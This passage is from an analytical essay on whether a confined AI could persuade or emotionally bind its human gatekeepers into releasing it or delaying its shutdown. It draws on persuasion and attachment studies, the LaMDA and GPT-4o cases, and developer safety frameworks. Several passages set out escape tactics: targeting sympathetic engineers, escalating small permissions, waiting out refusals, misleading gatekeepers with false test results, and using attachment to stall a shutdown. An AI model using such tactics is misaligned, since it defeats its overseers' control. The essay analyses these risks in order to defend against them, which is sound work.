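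The AI's main advantages are time and the ability to give real help. Over months it could learn what a gatekeeper cares about, and the gatekeeper might grow attached to it. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interests and show them true evidence that it is. Binder expects sufficiently intelligent AIs to be far better than people at finding actions that benefit both the listener and the AI.

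Suppose an AI offers to finish a gatekeeper's overdue project in exchange for access to one more database. Everything it says about the project may be true, and the gatekeeper would benefit. Granting access could still be a bad decision, because the danger comes later or falls on other people.

### People who already hold a firm belief

Many psychologists thought that argument could do little to change belief in conspiracy theories, because such beliefs meet emotional needs. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this with 2,190 Americans. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and gave their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo received their answers and argued against them for three rounds, which took about eight minutes. A control group discussed an unrelated topic with the AI.

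Participants rated their belief in their theory from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Discussing the theory with the AI reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the control chat did in the first experiment, and by 12.3 points more in the second. Everyone had started above 50. In the first experiment, 27.4 per cent of those who discussed their theory with the AI ended below 50, compared with 2.4 per cent of the control group. The rest of those who discussed their theory did not end up disbelieving it, although many had become less sure.

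The effect was smaller among people to whom the belief mattered more. For those who called the theory extremely important to their worldview, the reduction was 5.8 points (interval 0.3 to 11.4). For people with very little trust in AI, the estimated reduction was still about 10 points. A gatekeeper who cares about confinement and distrusts the AI should therefore be harder to persuade than the average participant, but probably not immune.

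Telling gatekeepers that the AI is trying to persuade them may not be enough to protect them either. *Just the Facts* (2026) reports that AI dialogues still reduced conspiracy beliefs when researchers disclosed that the AI was trying to persuade, and when they presented the exchange as a debate. Halving the length of the AI's replies made little difference. The effect shrank substantially only when researchers told the AI to persuade without factual evidence and arguments. But an AI that openly tries to correct a false belief gives people much less reason for suspicion than one that may be lying to escape.

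*Science* published the original experiments and later attached a warning to them. In *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, Phelan explained that the screening rules in the article did not match those in the published analysis, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello and colleagues sent *Science* a corrected analysis, which the journal was still evaluating when it issued the notice. They report that the new results match the old ones in direction, statistical significance and size.

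Independent replications are more reassuring than the researchers' own reanalysis. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*. Some of the 2024 figures may change, but the finding that an AI can weaken belief in conspiracy theories looks secure.

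It is less clear how much this tells us about gatekeepers, because the AI was usually arguing for the truth, since most of these theories are false. To persuade a gatekeeper who is right to refuse, the AI would have to hide the fact that the evidence favors refusal or rely on claims the gatekeeper could not check. This is possible, since Claude led many quiz takers to wrong answers, but they had no time to look anything up.

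Believing something is also different from deciding what to do. The researchers counted the AI as successful if conspiracy theorists began to doubt their theories. A gatekeeper may begin to doubt that the AI is dangerous and still refuse to let it out, because the rules say that such doubt is no reason to open the box.

### Getting people to act

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults that measured actions as well as opinions. An AI talked to each participant for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or the treatment of pigs. The researchers instructed it not to reveal this aim. To sign, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the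 campaign.

In the first experiment, the AI raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points over a control group. In the second, it raised the share by 19.7 points, from about 21 to about 40 per cent (Faisal, 2026, *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*). That is about one extra signature for every five people who talked to the AI.

Signing a petition is somewhat like granting a permission, because both are definite acts that people do in their own name. But signing takes almost no effort and rarely does harm. The AI also gained extra signatures mainly from people who already supported the cause, while it changed opinions mainly among people who didn't. A determined gatekeeper is more like someone who opposes the petition, so an AI might soften their opinion without getting them to act.

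However, some gatekeepers are not determined to resist. An engineer who already thinks the restrictions are excessive, but has never got round to loosening them, is like a supporter who has not yet signed. An AI that deals with many employees would do better to look for such an engineer than to try to persuade the head of security.

The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that got the most signatures. Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight sets of instructions in the second experiment. Giving facts about the issue was among the best ways to increase support for a petition but the worst way to get people to sign, raising signing by 16.2 points. An AI that could choose freely among all the methods raised signing the most, by 23.7 points.

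Leading people through increasingly specific commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge, was one of the more successful methods and added 20.6 points. An AI could do the same with a gatekeeper by asking for a harmless permission first.

The correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of AI model and conversation type, and 0.18 across the eight methods in the second experiment. Neither differed reliably from zero. But with so few data points, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.55 and 0.8, so the experiments do not show that the two effects are unrelated.

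The results show that an AI's ability to change opinions is a poor guide to its ability to get people to act. We can't work out how often an AI would get a gatekeeper to act from the 13 points by which it shifts opinions on a policy. An AI that is mediocre at changing opinions might still be good at getting sympathetic people to do something.

### Evidence from outside the laboratory

Voters in an election campaign have stronger commitments than most survey participants, and they hear from both sides. In 2025 Hause Lin and colleagues reported experiments during campaigns in the United States, Canada and Poland, in which people talked to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. Simon notes that these conversations changed candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements do, and that the AI again persuaded people mainly with relevant facts and evidence. But the voters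 had still agreed to take part, and stating a preference is easier than releasing a confined AI.

Tadepalli calls this "easy-mode persuasion", because participants give the AI their attention and let it write long, coherent arguments. He contrasts it with the American midterm elections of November 2026, when campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of the spending and did badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertisements had won voters over, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

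These figures are weak evidence of how persuasive an AI would be in conversation. An advertisement, even one made by an AI, cannot answer a viewer's objections. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons, and a poll taken after people had seen the advertisements would already reflect any effect.

Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more useful. One campaign that used AI chatbots to canvass voters found that 1.7 per cent of the people it contacted replied, and that 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is two or three in every thousand people contacted. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread, and some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because no one else was replying.

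Linch accepts much of this and gives the real-world record more weight than the experiments. But he adds that experimenters, for practical and ethical reasons, may not be drawing out their models' full persuasive ability. An AI that lied freely could be more persuasive than one whose researchers answer to an ethics board. The covert accounts on Reddit, which invented personal histories and changed many minds, are some evidence for this.

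The election results could mean either that AI persuades people less outside surveys or that persuasive conversations seldom happen there. A field experiment with a comparison group separates these explanations. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot for everyday tasks and recruited 3,160 registered voters to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they secretly told the chatbot to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users kept the normal chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

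Eight weeks of hints moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hints would have moved about 1 per cent of voters and the open conversation 21 per cent.

Missed opportunities explain part of the gap. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of its conversations with the people it was supposed to persuade. Of these people, 40 per cent never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But among people who heard the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The hints were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

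Repetition did not help either. Some users' earlier conversations suggested that they would give the chatbot many openings to persuade them. These users went on to have more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the users with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

A gatekeeper has to discuss what the AI may do, so the AI would have chances to persuade them. That makes the open conversation the better comparison for an AI asking for permission.

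The weak hints are a better comparison for an AI that tries to change its keepers' general attitude through remarks made during other work. Users of the persuasive chatbot were also slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to keep using it. A suspicious gatekeeper would presumably be more likely to notice. But none of this tests Vinge's scenario, in which the prisoner never has to ask for release.

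### A small chance, many times over

Suppose an AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of persuading a gatekeeper in any one conversation. The gatekeeper could reasonably feel secure at those odds. But if the conversations are independent, the chance that the AI succeeds at least once in 200 of them is 1 − 0.995<sup>200</sup>, or about 63 per cent. At one per working day, 200 conversations take less than a year.

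Suppose two gatekeepers must both approve each request, and the AI still has a 0.5 per cent chance with each. If their decisions are independent, both will approve one request in 40,000 on average (0.005 × 0.005). Over 200 requests, the chance of release is about 0.5 per cent.

The second gatekeeper seems to make the box more than a hundred times safer, but both results depend heavily on the assumption of independence. The table shows how the results change under different assumptions. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

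| Assumption | Chance of release over 200 conversations with each gatekeeper |
|---|---|
| One gatekeeper, 0.5% every time | 63% |
| Half of gatekeepers never give way, and the rest have a 1% chance every time | 43% |
| One gatekeeper in 200 gives way at once, and the others never do | 0.5% |
| The chance rises steadily from 0.5% to 2.5% | 95% |
| After each refusal there is a 5% chance that someone cuts the AI off | 9% |
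| Two gatekeepers decide independently on each request | 0.5% |
| Two gatekeepers, but the second agrees half the time when the first has agreed | 39% |
| Two independent gatekeepers, whose approvals never expire | 40% |

The outcomes of conversations with the same person are unlikely to be independent, because some people are harder to persuade than others. If a gatekeeper has refused a hundred times, they are probably stubborn, and the next conversation is less dangerous than the first. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) reports some evidence of such differences from a study that asked people for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. Of 84 people, 44 barely changed their opinion, while the other 40 changed theirs a lot early on and then moved partway back.

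The method that sorted people into these two groups produces groups even when people vary smoothly, so the divide may be less sharp than it seems. The experiment also covered only single conversations of a few messages. But if every further message had the same chance of success, we would not expect early movement followed by drift. The quiz takers who learned to distrust Claude are further evidence that the chance does not stay the same.

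An AI can also learn from its failures. Over several weeks, it may discover that a gatekeeper ignores appeals to scientific progress but worries about a sick relative. Each small favour may also make the next one easier to ask for. The AI's chance of success would then rise, and the simple calculation would make the box look safer than it is.

A gatekeeper who finds the AI pushy can report it, whereas a participant in most survey experiments can only give it a low rating. Even a small chance of being cut off after each refusal lowers the total risk a great deal, because the AI can no longer count on 200 attempts. An AI that understood this would wait for promising moments, so it would make fewer attempts, each with a better chance of success.

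Two gatekeepers may also fail together. If the AI misleads one with a false test result, the same result will probably mislead the other. The second gatekeeper may also treat the first one's approval as evidence that someone has checked the request. If each relies on the other to check, two signatures provide little more protection than one.

The last row of the table depends on whether both gatekeepers must approve on the same occasion. The figure of 0.5 per cent assumes that they must. If the first approval stays valid while the AI works on the second gatekeeper, the AI needs to persuade each of them only once during the year, and the chance of that is 0.63 × 0.63, or 40 per cent. If approvals expired quickly, most of the protection would be restored, even though neither person would be harder to persuade.

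### Does human persuadability have a low ceiling?

These calculations all assume a chance of success per conversation, and people disagree about how high a very capable AI could push it. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argued in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than most of us think. In his account, listeners compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. Propaganda mostly works on people who already agree with it. If Mercier is right, listeners' caution limits persuasion more than speakers' lack of skill does, so a cleverer speaker would gain little.

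Some evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that people are hard to persuade. After the Korean War, many Americans feared that Chinese prison camps had brainwashed prisoners of war. But only 21 American prisoners refused to go home, while more than 4,000 returned, even though their captors had controlled almost everything about their lives for months or years. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman reviewed 49 field experiments on American campaigns and found that contact with voters had minimal persuasive effects in general elections.

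But every persuader in those examples was human. People's record of resisting one another cannot show how well they would resist a more skilful persuader. The AI systems that beat champion debaters had already surpassed the best human persuaders in that experiment. Velez and colleagues note that the *Science* study left the upper limit of AI persuasion as a topic for future work.

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, thinks AI could significantly exceed the best human persuaders in the near future without using "cognitive exploits", messages that hijack a mind as malicious code hijacks a program. Linch asks readers to imagine an AI substantially better at politics than Bill Clinton, or at diplomacy than the Chinese premier Zhou Enlai. Such an AI would fall short of what Person2 claimed, but might still get past many gatekeepers.

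Mercier's account is also compatible with the honest bargains that Binder describes. The caution Mercier describes protects people from bad reasons while letting them accept good ones. Even if manipulation has limited power, an AI that can show a gatekeeper real benefits may not meet much resistance. Binder treats this kind of persuasion as a lower bound on what an AI could achieve. That bound is less secure when release would be a disaster, because an honest and complete account of the consequences would not support release. The AI would have to leave something out, and its success would depend on whether the gatekeeper could find the omission.

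The evidence favours Mercier for present systems facing an alert and determined person, because people with firm beliefs are harder to persuade, hints have little effect, and repeated contact can create distrust. It does not support a fixed limit on how persuasive future systems could be, because no experiment has come close to measuring one. If a gatekeeper's true chance of giving way were 0.5 per cent, a study of 200 gatekeepers would have a 37 per cent chance of recording no releases. Researchers would need about 600 refusals in a row, from people who believed they were guarding something real, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance was below 0.5 per cent.

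## Can an AI win people over through attachment?

A gatekeeper might help an AI out of fondness, even if the AI hasn't won any argument. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again after an AI had used facts to persuade them, most of the effect had faded within ten months. Attachment, by contrast, can grow with each conversation. People become attached to language models, and some have taken a model's side against the company that made it. There is much less evidence that attachment would lead someone to release a dangerous system.

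### A month with a warm or a cold model

The best evidence on how attachment develops comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), a study by AISI and the University of Oxford. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

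The researchers made the model more or less relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and shows interest in them. A relationship-avoiding model is formal and impersonal. The researchers controlled this with a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the model's internal calculations to shift its behaviour. They trained the vector on pairs of replies, one warm and one cold, and applied it to the open model Llama 3.1 70B at five strengths, from −1 (coldest) through 0 (the model's usual behaviour) to +1 (warmest).

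Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of the five versions. They also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or UK politics and whether the model had access to earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions roughly a month later.

After the first conversation, people rated the warm models 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm models and got used to the cold ones. On average, they found both kinds equally helpful.

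Participants grew more attached to the models even as they came to like them less. Each week, they rated how sad they were that the week's conversations had finished. Averaged over the month, those with warm models were 6 points sadder than those with cold ones. Sadness rose by about 2 points a week across all versions, and slightly faster with the warmer ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose the model. Some may have been sorry to lose a paid daily routine, since sadness also rose with the cold models, though less. Meanwhile, participants' sense that the model understood them fell by 1.7 points a week.

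Attachment peaked at a strength of about 0.5, and the warmest model produced less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was about as warm as Llama at a strength of 0.28, so ordinary assistants were already fairly close to the peak. Giving the model a memory of earlier conversations made little difference.

To test behaviour at the end of the study, the researchers told participants that the servers were about to shut down and that they could either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Of the daily users, 44 per cent said goodbye, compared with about 28 per cent of those who had talked to the model in only one session.

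The 28 per cent suggests that many of the farewells were ordinary politeness. The researchers did not randomly assign people to daily or single use, so the extra conversations may not explain the whole difference between the groups. About one in ten daily users dropped out before the end, and they may have been the least attached.

On average, people did not say goodbye to warm models more often than to cold ones. Goodbyes were most common with moderately warm models, but they were also frequent with the coldest. Nearly 16 per cent of those who said goodbye to the coldest model felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. People who said goodbye had reported much more sadness about parting (66 points) than those who did not (36 points).

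A month with a warm model also changed people's beliefs. Compared with people who had a cold model, they rated it 14 points closer to "friend" on a scale from tool to friend, and rated AI systems in general as seeming 11 points more conscious. Their belief that AI really is conscious was 5 points higher, although most participants still thought it was not. A single session had no detectable effect on that belief. This could matter to a gatekeeper, because someone who thinks a confined AI can suffer has a moral reason to let it out.

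### The engineer who took LaMDA's side

Blake Lemoine, a senior software engineer at Google, tested the company's chatbot LaMDA for prejudice. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), he first asked it about religion for work, then continued out of personal interest. "And then one day it told me it had a soul," he recalled. According to Popular Science's *Unpacking Google's 'sentient' AI controversy*, he had spent months testing the chatbot by the time his views became public.

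Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, or capable of experience, and tried to protect it. *LaMDA Comes Alive?* reports that he hired a lawyer to defend the chatbot's right to exist and spoke to a member of the US House Judiciary Committee. He also published some of his conversations with LaMDA. In June 2022 Google put him on paid leave for breaching confidentiality, which ended his access to LaMDA. The company had fired him by the end of July, according to Fortune (2022). He wrote "I miss you" in a blog post addressed partly to the chatbot.

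LaMDA did not need a plan to have this effect. The philosophers Curtis and Savulescu quote an exchange in which Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if that was true. LaMDA replied, "Absolutely." A chatbot that tends to agree with whatever a question assumes would give the same answer without wanting anything.

Warmth and agreement may also go together. When Kirk and colleagues tested their steering vector for sycophancy, a tendency to tell people what they want to hear, Llama's score rose from 37 per cent at the coldest setting they tried to 89 per cent at the warmest. (Both settings were more extreme than those in the main study.)

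As a tester, Lemoine was a gatekeeper in a broad sense. He took the chatbot's side despite his technical knowledge and his instructions to look for faults. But he had much less power than the gatekeeper in an AI-box game, and said he had never had access to LaMDA's internal workings. He appealed to outsiders instead, and Google removed him.

Google pointed out that hundreds of researchers and engineers had talked to LaMDA and that nobody else had claimed it seemed alive. But a company with several hundred testers might expect about one to react as Lemoine did. He may also have been unusually receptive, since he described himself as a Christian mystic priest and drew on his faith to judge whether a machine could have a soul.

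But others have reacted similarly. The forum post *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT* addresses ordinary users who believe that their chatbot has awakened because of its special relationship with them. Individually, such users have no authority over the system, but a large group of attached customers can pressure the people who do.

### The campaigns to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Many protested on social media under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days the company brought GPT-4o back as an option.

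*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27 per cent expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion, and 13 per cent concerned its usefulness for work. Others objected that OpenAI had taken away their choice of model, so the campaign was about more than attachment. The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they show how strongly some people felt but not how many users agreed.

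The reprieve lasted about six months. Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September 2025 that ChatGPT could move an emotional conversation to another model partway through, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. Wu also reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Programmers could still use versions of the model through OpenAI's paid interface, but Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that this access will end in January 2027.

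Some supporters now want GPT-4o to be permanently available. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes an October 2026 proposal that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone with suitable hardware could then run it, and OpenAI could never take it back. That may be reasonable for an outdated model that the public used for almost two years, but publishing a dangerous model's weights would release it about as completely as possible.

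OpenAI brought GPT-4o back because its customers objected, which suggests that an AI could influence gatekeepers through other people's attachment to it, even if the gatekeepers are not fond of it themselves. One member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model and I hope it dies soon", in a post that Wu quotes. But OpenAI gave up little by restoring a familiar product, and it later withdrew the model despite the campaign. Protests would presumably have less effect if the company believed that the model could cause a disaster.

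GPT-4o did not need a plan to win people's attachment either. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. Ordinary commercial training could produce such a model without anyone intending it. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences people express after single conversations, when warm models are most appealing.

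A campaign can also continue after a model's retirement, because companies seldom delete their old models and can reverse the retirement as long as they have the weights. Caswell (2026), in *Where do old AI models go when they die?*, reports that at least one company keeps its old models in storage and "interviews" them before they retire.

### Would an attached gatekeeper release an AI?

Attachment would help a confined AI only if it changed what a gatekeeper did. Kirk and colleagues had their models ask participants each week to donate part of a £5 bonus to charity, but left the results for a separate paper. Their published findings show that people become attached to a model, but not whether they do what it asks.

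*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) did test whether people would comply with a request, in a small experiment. For a week, 22 volunteers exchanged messages with two partners, a person and an AI that posed as a person. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded ten of them (46 per cent) and the human partner persuaded four (18 per cent). The two partners recommended different apps, which may explain part of the gap. The volunteers also had no reason to refuse, whereas a gatekeeper would have one and would know that the request came from an AI.

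*The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) found that people who felt closer to a chatbot gave more to the charity it was raising money for, about €1 more for each extra point of closeness. But generous people may simply feel closer to a chatbot that is collecting for a good cause.

The most devoted users are also a poor guide to how staff would behave. People who campaigned for GPT-4o had chosen to spend time with it, while a company can choose gatekeepers who show no such interest. Kirk and colleagues largely avoided this problem by assigning people to models at random, and the effects they found were modest. They classed 23 per cent of daily users as showing signs of dependency, meaning they became sadder about parting from the model while liking it less. For every 23 people who had a warm model instead of a cold one, about one extra person showed this pattern. The figure was one in 11 when the study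 compared personal conversations with a warm model to political ones with a cold model.

In a team of 100 gatekeepers, those rates would mean about four and nine extra people. However, the classification counted only the direction of each person's change, so some may have changed very little. None of the participants had to choose between the AI and their duty, and they lacked the resolve, rules and colleagues that a gatekeeper would have.

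Companies could rotate staff before they become attached. A single session had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later, which suggests that very short postings would help. But someone who has worked with a model for months may be better at noticing when its behaviour changes, which is a reason to keep them in place. The study lasted only four weeks, so it cannot show whether attachment would keep growing over a posting of several months.

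Limiting conversations to work topics might also help. People who discussed personal matters relied on the model more than those who discussed politics, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. But this rule could be hard to maintain, as Lemoine's case shows, since his personal conversations with LaMDA grew out of his work.

Gausen notes that an AI might also use its rapport with someone, and what it has learned about them, to persuade them more effectively. A gatekeeper who would reject a stranger's excuse for a suspicious test result might accept it from an AI that has been helpful for months.

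Attachment may be a greater danger when a gatekeeper has to switch an AI off than when the AI asks for release. Lemoine hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist, and GPT-4o's supporters began by asking OpenAI to keep it running. A gatekeeper who would never break the rules to free an AI might still delay shutting it down, ask for another test, or argue that the evidence against it is weak. A company could reduce this risk by giving the shutdown decision to someone who does not work with the model.

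## Can dangerous social skill be left out of an AI or caught by testing?

The people guarding an AI can take precautions such as rotating staff and keeping conversations to work topics. A developer could also build an AI that knows little about people, or test each new model for dangerous social skill before relying on anyone to guard it. Leaving the skill out would make language models much less useful. Testing is more practical, but the leading developers' policies on manipulation are mostly about people misusing a model, and less about a model persuading its own gatekeepers.

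### An AI that knows little about people

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant, researchers at DeepMind and MIRI, called for more work on AI that does not model humans. A human model, as they use the term, is anything an AI learns about how people think or what they prefer and approve of. Most plans for safe AI rely on such models, because an AI can hardly serve people's preferences without learning what they are.

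Kumar and Garrabrant's main worry is that an AI's work is harder to check if the AI has a model of humans. Suppose an AI designs a transit system and engineers review the design. If the AI knows only about trains and traffic, a design that looks good probably is good, but if it also knows what reviewers like, the design may look good because the AI fitted it to the reviewers. They compare this to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject, which makes a high mark weaker evidence of what the student knows.

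Suppose, for illustration, that half of an AI's designs are good and reviewers approve all of those. If they also approve one bad design in ten, about 91 per cent of the approved designs are good. If the AI has learned what reviewers overlook, and they approve eight bad designs in ten, the figure falls to about 56 per cent. A gatekeeper who assesses an AI's case for release is in the same position as these reviewers.

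Kumar and Garrabrant also wrote that "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". An AI that predicts people's reactions accurately might need only a small change, such as a programming mistake, to start using those predictions against them. An AI without a model of humans would have more trouble hiding its intentions or guessing what its keepers will miss.

A 2020 proposal called STEM AI would apply the idea to science by training a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also use tools that examine the model's internal workings to check that its reasoning was limited to those problems. This check matters because a model trained only on technical problems might still build a second model without the same limits.

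If it worked, STEM AI would excel at physics but be unable to read people, a combination that Premise 4 rules out. It would also suit confinement, because Chalmers's leakproof box had to keep out information about people. A developer who trained a model this way would at least be trying to meet that condition.

### What it would cost

An AI that does not understand people needs very precise instructions. Someone has to turn a vague wish into a technical problem that makes no reference to human preferences, and the AI will ignore anything they forget to specify. It is doubtful that even the transit system could be specified this way, since its purpose is to carry people where they want to go.

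STEM AI could still be very valuable for designing medicines or materials. But it could not manage a team or help with research on aligning other AIs with human values, because that requires thinking about humans. Its inventions might also make it easier for someone else to build a more dangerous AI, without making that AI any safer.

Keeping an AI from modeling humans also conflicts with close supervision. If people inspect an AI's reasoning and correct it during training, the AI can learn about them from their corrections. A developer would have to give up some oversight to keep the AI ignorant of people, and it is not obvious that this would make the AI safer overall.

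An AI kept ignorant of people may not stay that way. Kumar and Garrabrant note that even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it, though they thought an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be much less likely to develop models of humans than one trained on human text and video. DeepMind's AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, shows that training without human examples can work in a narrow field. But developers trained today's most capable general systems on human writing.

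Training a language model only on scientific writing would not keep social skill out of it. Scientists write papers to convince other scientists, and textbook authors anticipate their readers' mistakes. If the developer then used human ratings to improve the model's answers, the model would also learn what its raters like.

In the persuasion experiments, which came after Kumar and Garrabrant wrote in 2019, AI seems to have succeeded largely by supplying relevant information, which takes little understanding of people. An AI that knew only science could therefore still convince an engineer that a dangerous procedure was safe, if it could explain itself clearly. It would be worse at choosing when to make its case, noticing a gatekeeper's doubts or exploiting a friendship. Leaving out human models would probably reduce an AI's ability to manipulate people more than its ability to persuade them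 with technical arguments.

### Filtering what a model learns

A less drastic approach is to keep the language model and remove only its dangerous abilities. Developers can filter the training data or try to make a finished model forget them, which researchers call unlearning. The best-known experiments concern biological weapons.

In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from a training set and trained several models from scratch on the rest. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, which is small by current standards. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities. They also found it hard to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, even by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. However, the models could still use dangerous information that someone gave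 them during a conversation.

Unlearning has proved easier to undo. In 2024 Nathaniel Li and colleagues used unlearning to reduce a model's score on questions about hazardous biology from about 64 to 31 per cent, where guessing would give 25 per cent, with little effect on its general knowledge. Jakub Łucki and colleagues then recovered most of the lost ability by training a model on just ten unrelated examples, which suggests that the method had hidden the knowledge without erasing it.

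None of these experiments tried to remove social skill, which would be much harder to remove. Detailed knowledge of dangerous pathogens appears in a fairly small number of specialised documents, but persuasion appears in advertisements, novels, court judgments, job applications and most arguments on the internet. A filter that removed all of this would leave little to train on, and the resulting model might not understand what its users were asking for.

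A persuader can also learn a lot during a conversation. A model that has never read how to make a pathogen may be unable to work it out, but a model that knows nothing about a gatekeeper can learn from the gatekeeper's replies. As in the case where O'Brien and colleagues' filter failed, the model gets what it needs from the conversation.

A narrower filter might be more realistic. A developer could remove documents about its own staff, security procedures and methods of monitoring AI. The model could still persuade people in general, but it would have less information about the people it had to persuade. This would help most with an isolated model, since one that worked inside the company would soon come across the same information in emails and code.

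Developers can also train a model to refuse requests to manipulate people, but the model keeps the skill, and further training can overcome the refusals, as it did with Dalmiere and colleagues' Llama model.

### What developers watch for

If developers can't leave the skill out, they need to notice when it becomes dangerous. The leading companies publish policies that name the abilities they consider most dangerous and describe what they will do when a model acquires them. They have disagreed about whether to include persuasion.

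OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first policy, from 2023. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the policy's most serious level, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act on a belief that goes against their interests. Such a model could presumably persuade most gatekeepers to release it.

OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) closely tracks a risk only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. To count as severe, a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI wrote that persuasion did not fit these criteria and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. The company said in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it would rely on rules for its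 models' behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

This reasoning fits political propaganda better than it fits a gatekeeper's decision. Propaganda usually works slowly and other people can answer it, but a single wrong decision by a gatekeeper could release a dangerous AI before anyone had time to respond. Mowshowitz found OpenAI's argument entirely unpersuasive. He reports that output from OpenAI's own model, o3, described the argument as "logically coherent but strategically unconvincing" and recommended bringing persuasion back, at least as a subject of research.

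OpenAI set up research categories for abilities that it was not yet ready to track fully. One covers the ability to carry out long series of actions without human direction, and includes successful social engineering. Another covers models that undermine their own safeguards, for example through deception. OpenAI therefore still had reason to study how an AI might trick an employee, but it no longer had a threshold for persuasive ability itself.

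By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation five months later. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where this could reasonably result in severe harm. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on manipulation is at an early stage. It recommends only moderate security for such models, arguing that manipulation causes harm fairly slowly and that society can defend itself.

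Anthropic wrote in 2024 that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but that it did not yet understand the ability well enough to make commitments about it. Its Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025 covers harmful manipulation and sets out tiers for evaluating models' capabilities. Anthropic says the framework serves to meet California's law on advanced AI and other legal requirements. Anthropic also has a voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July.

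Legal requirements also led OpenAI to address manipulation again. Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must assess several risks, including harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company meets the European and Californian rules and lists manipulation as one of four categories of risk. It sets three tiers of severity each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says its approach to manipulation is still exploratory and that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

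Monitoring makes sense for election interference, which needs many accounts and leaves traces, but it would come too late for a gatekeeper deciding whether to release the model.

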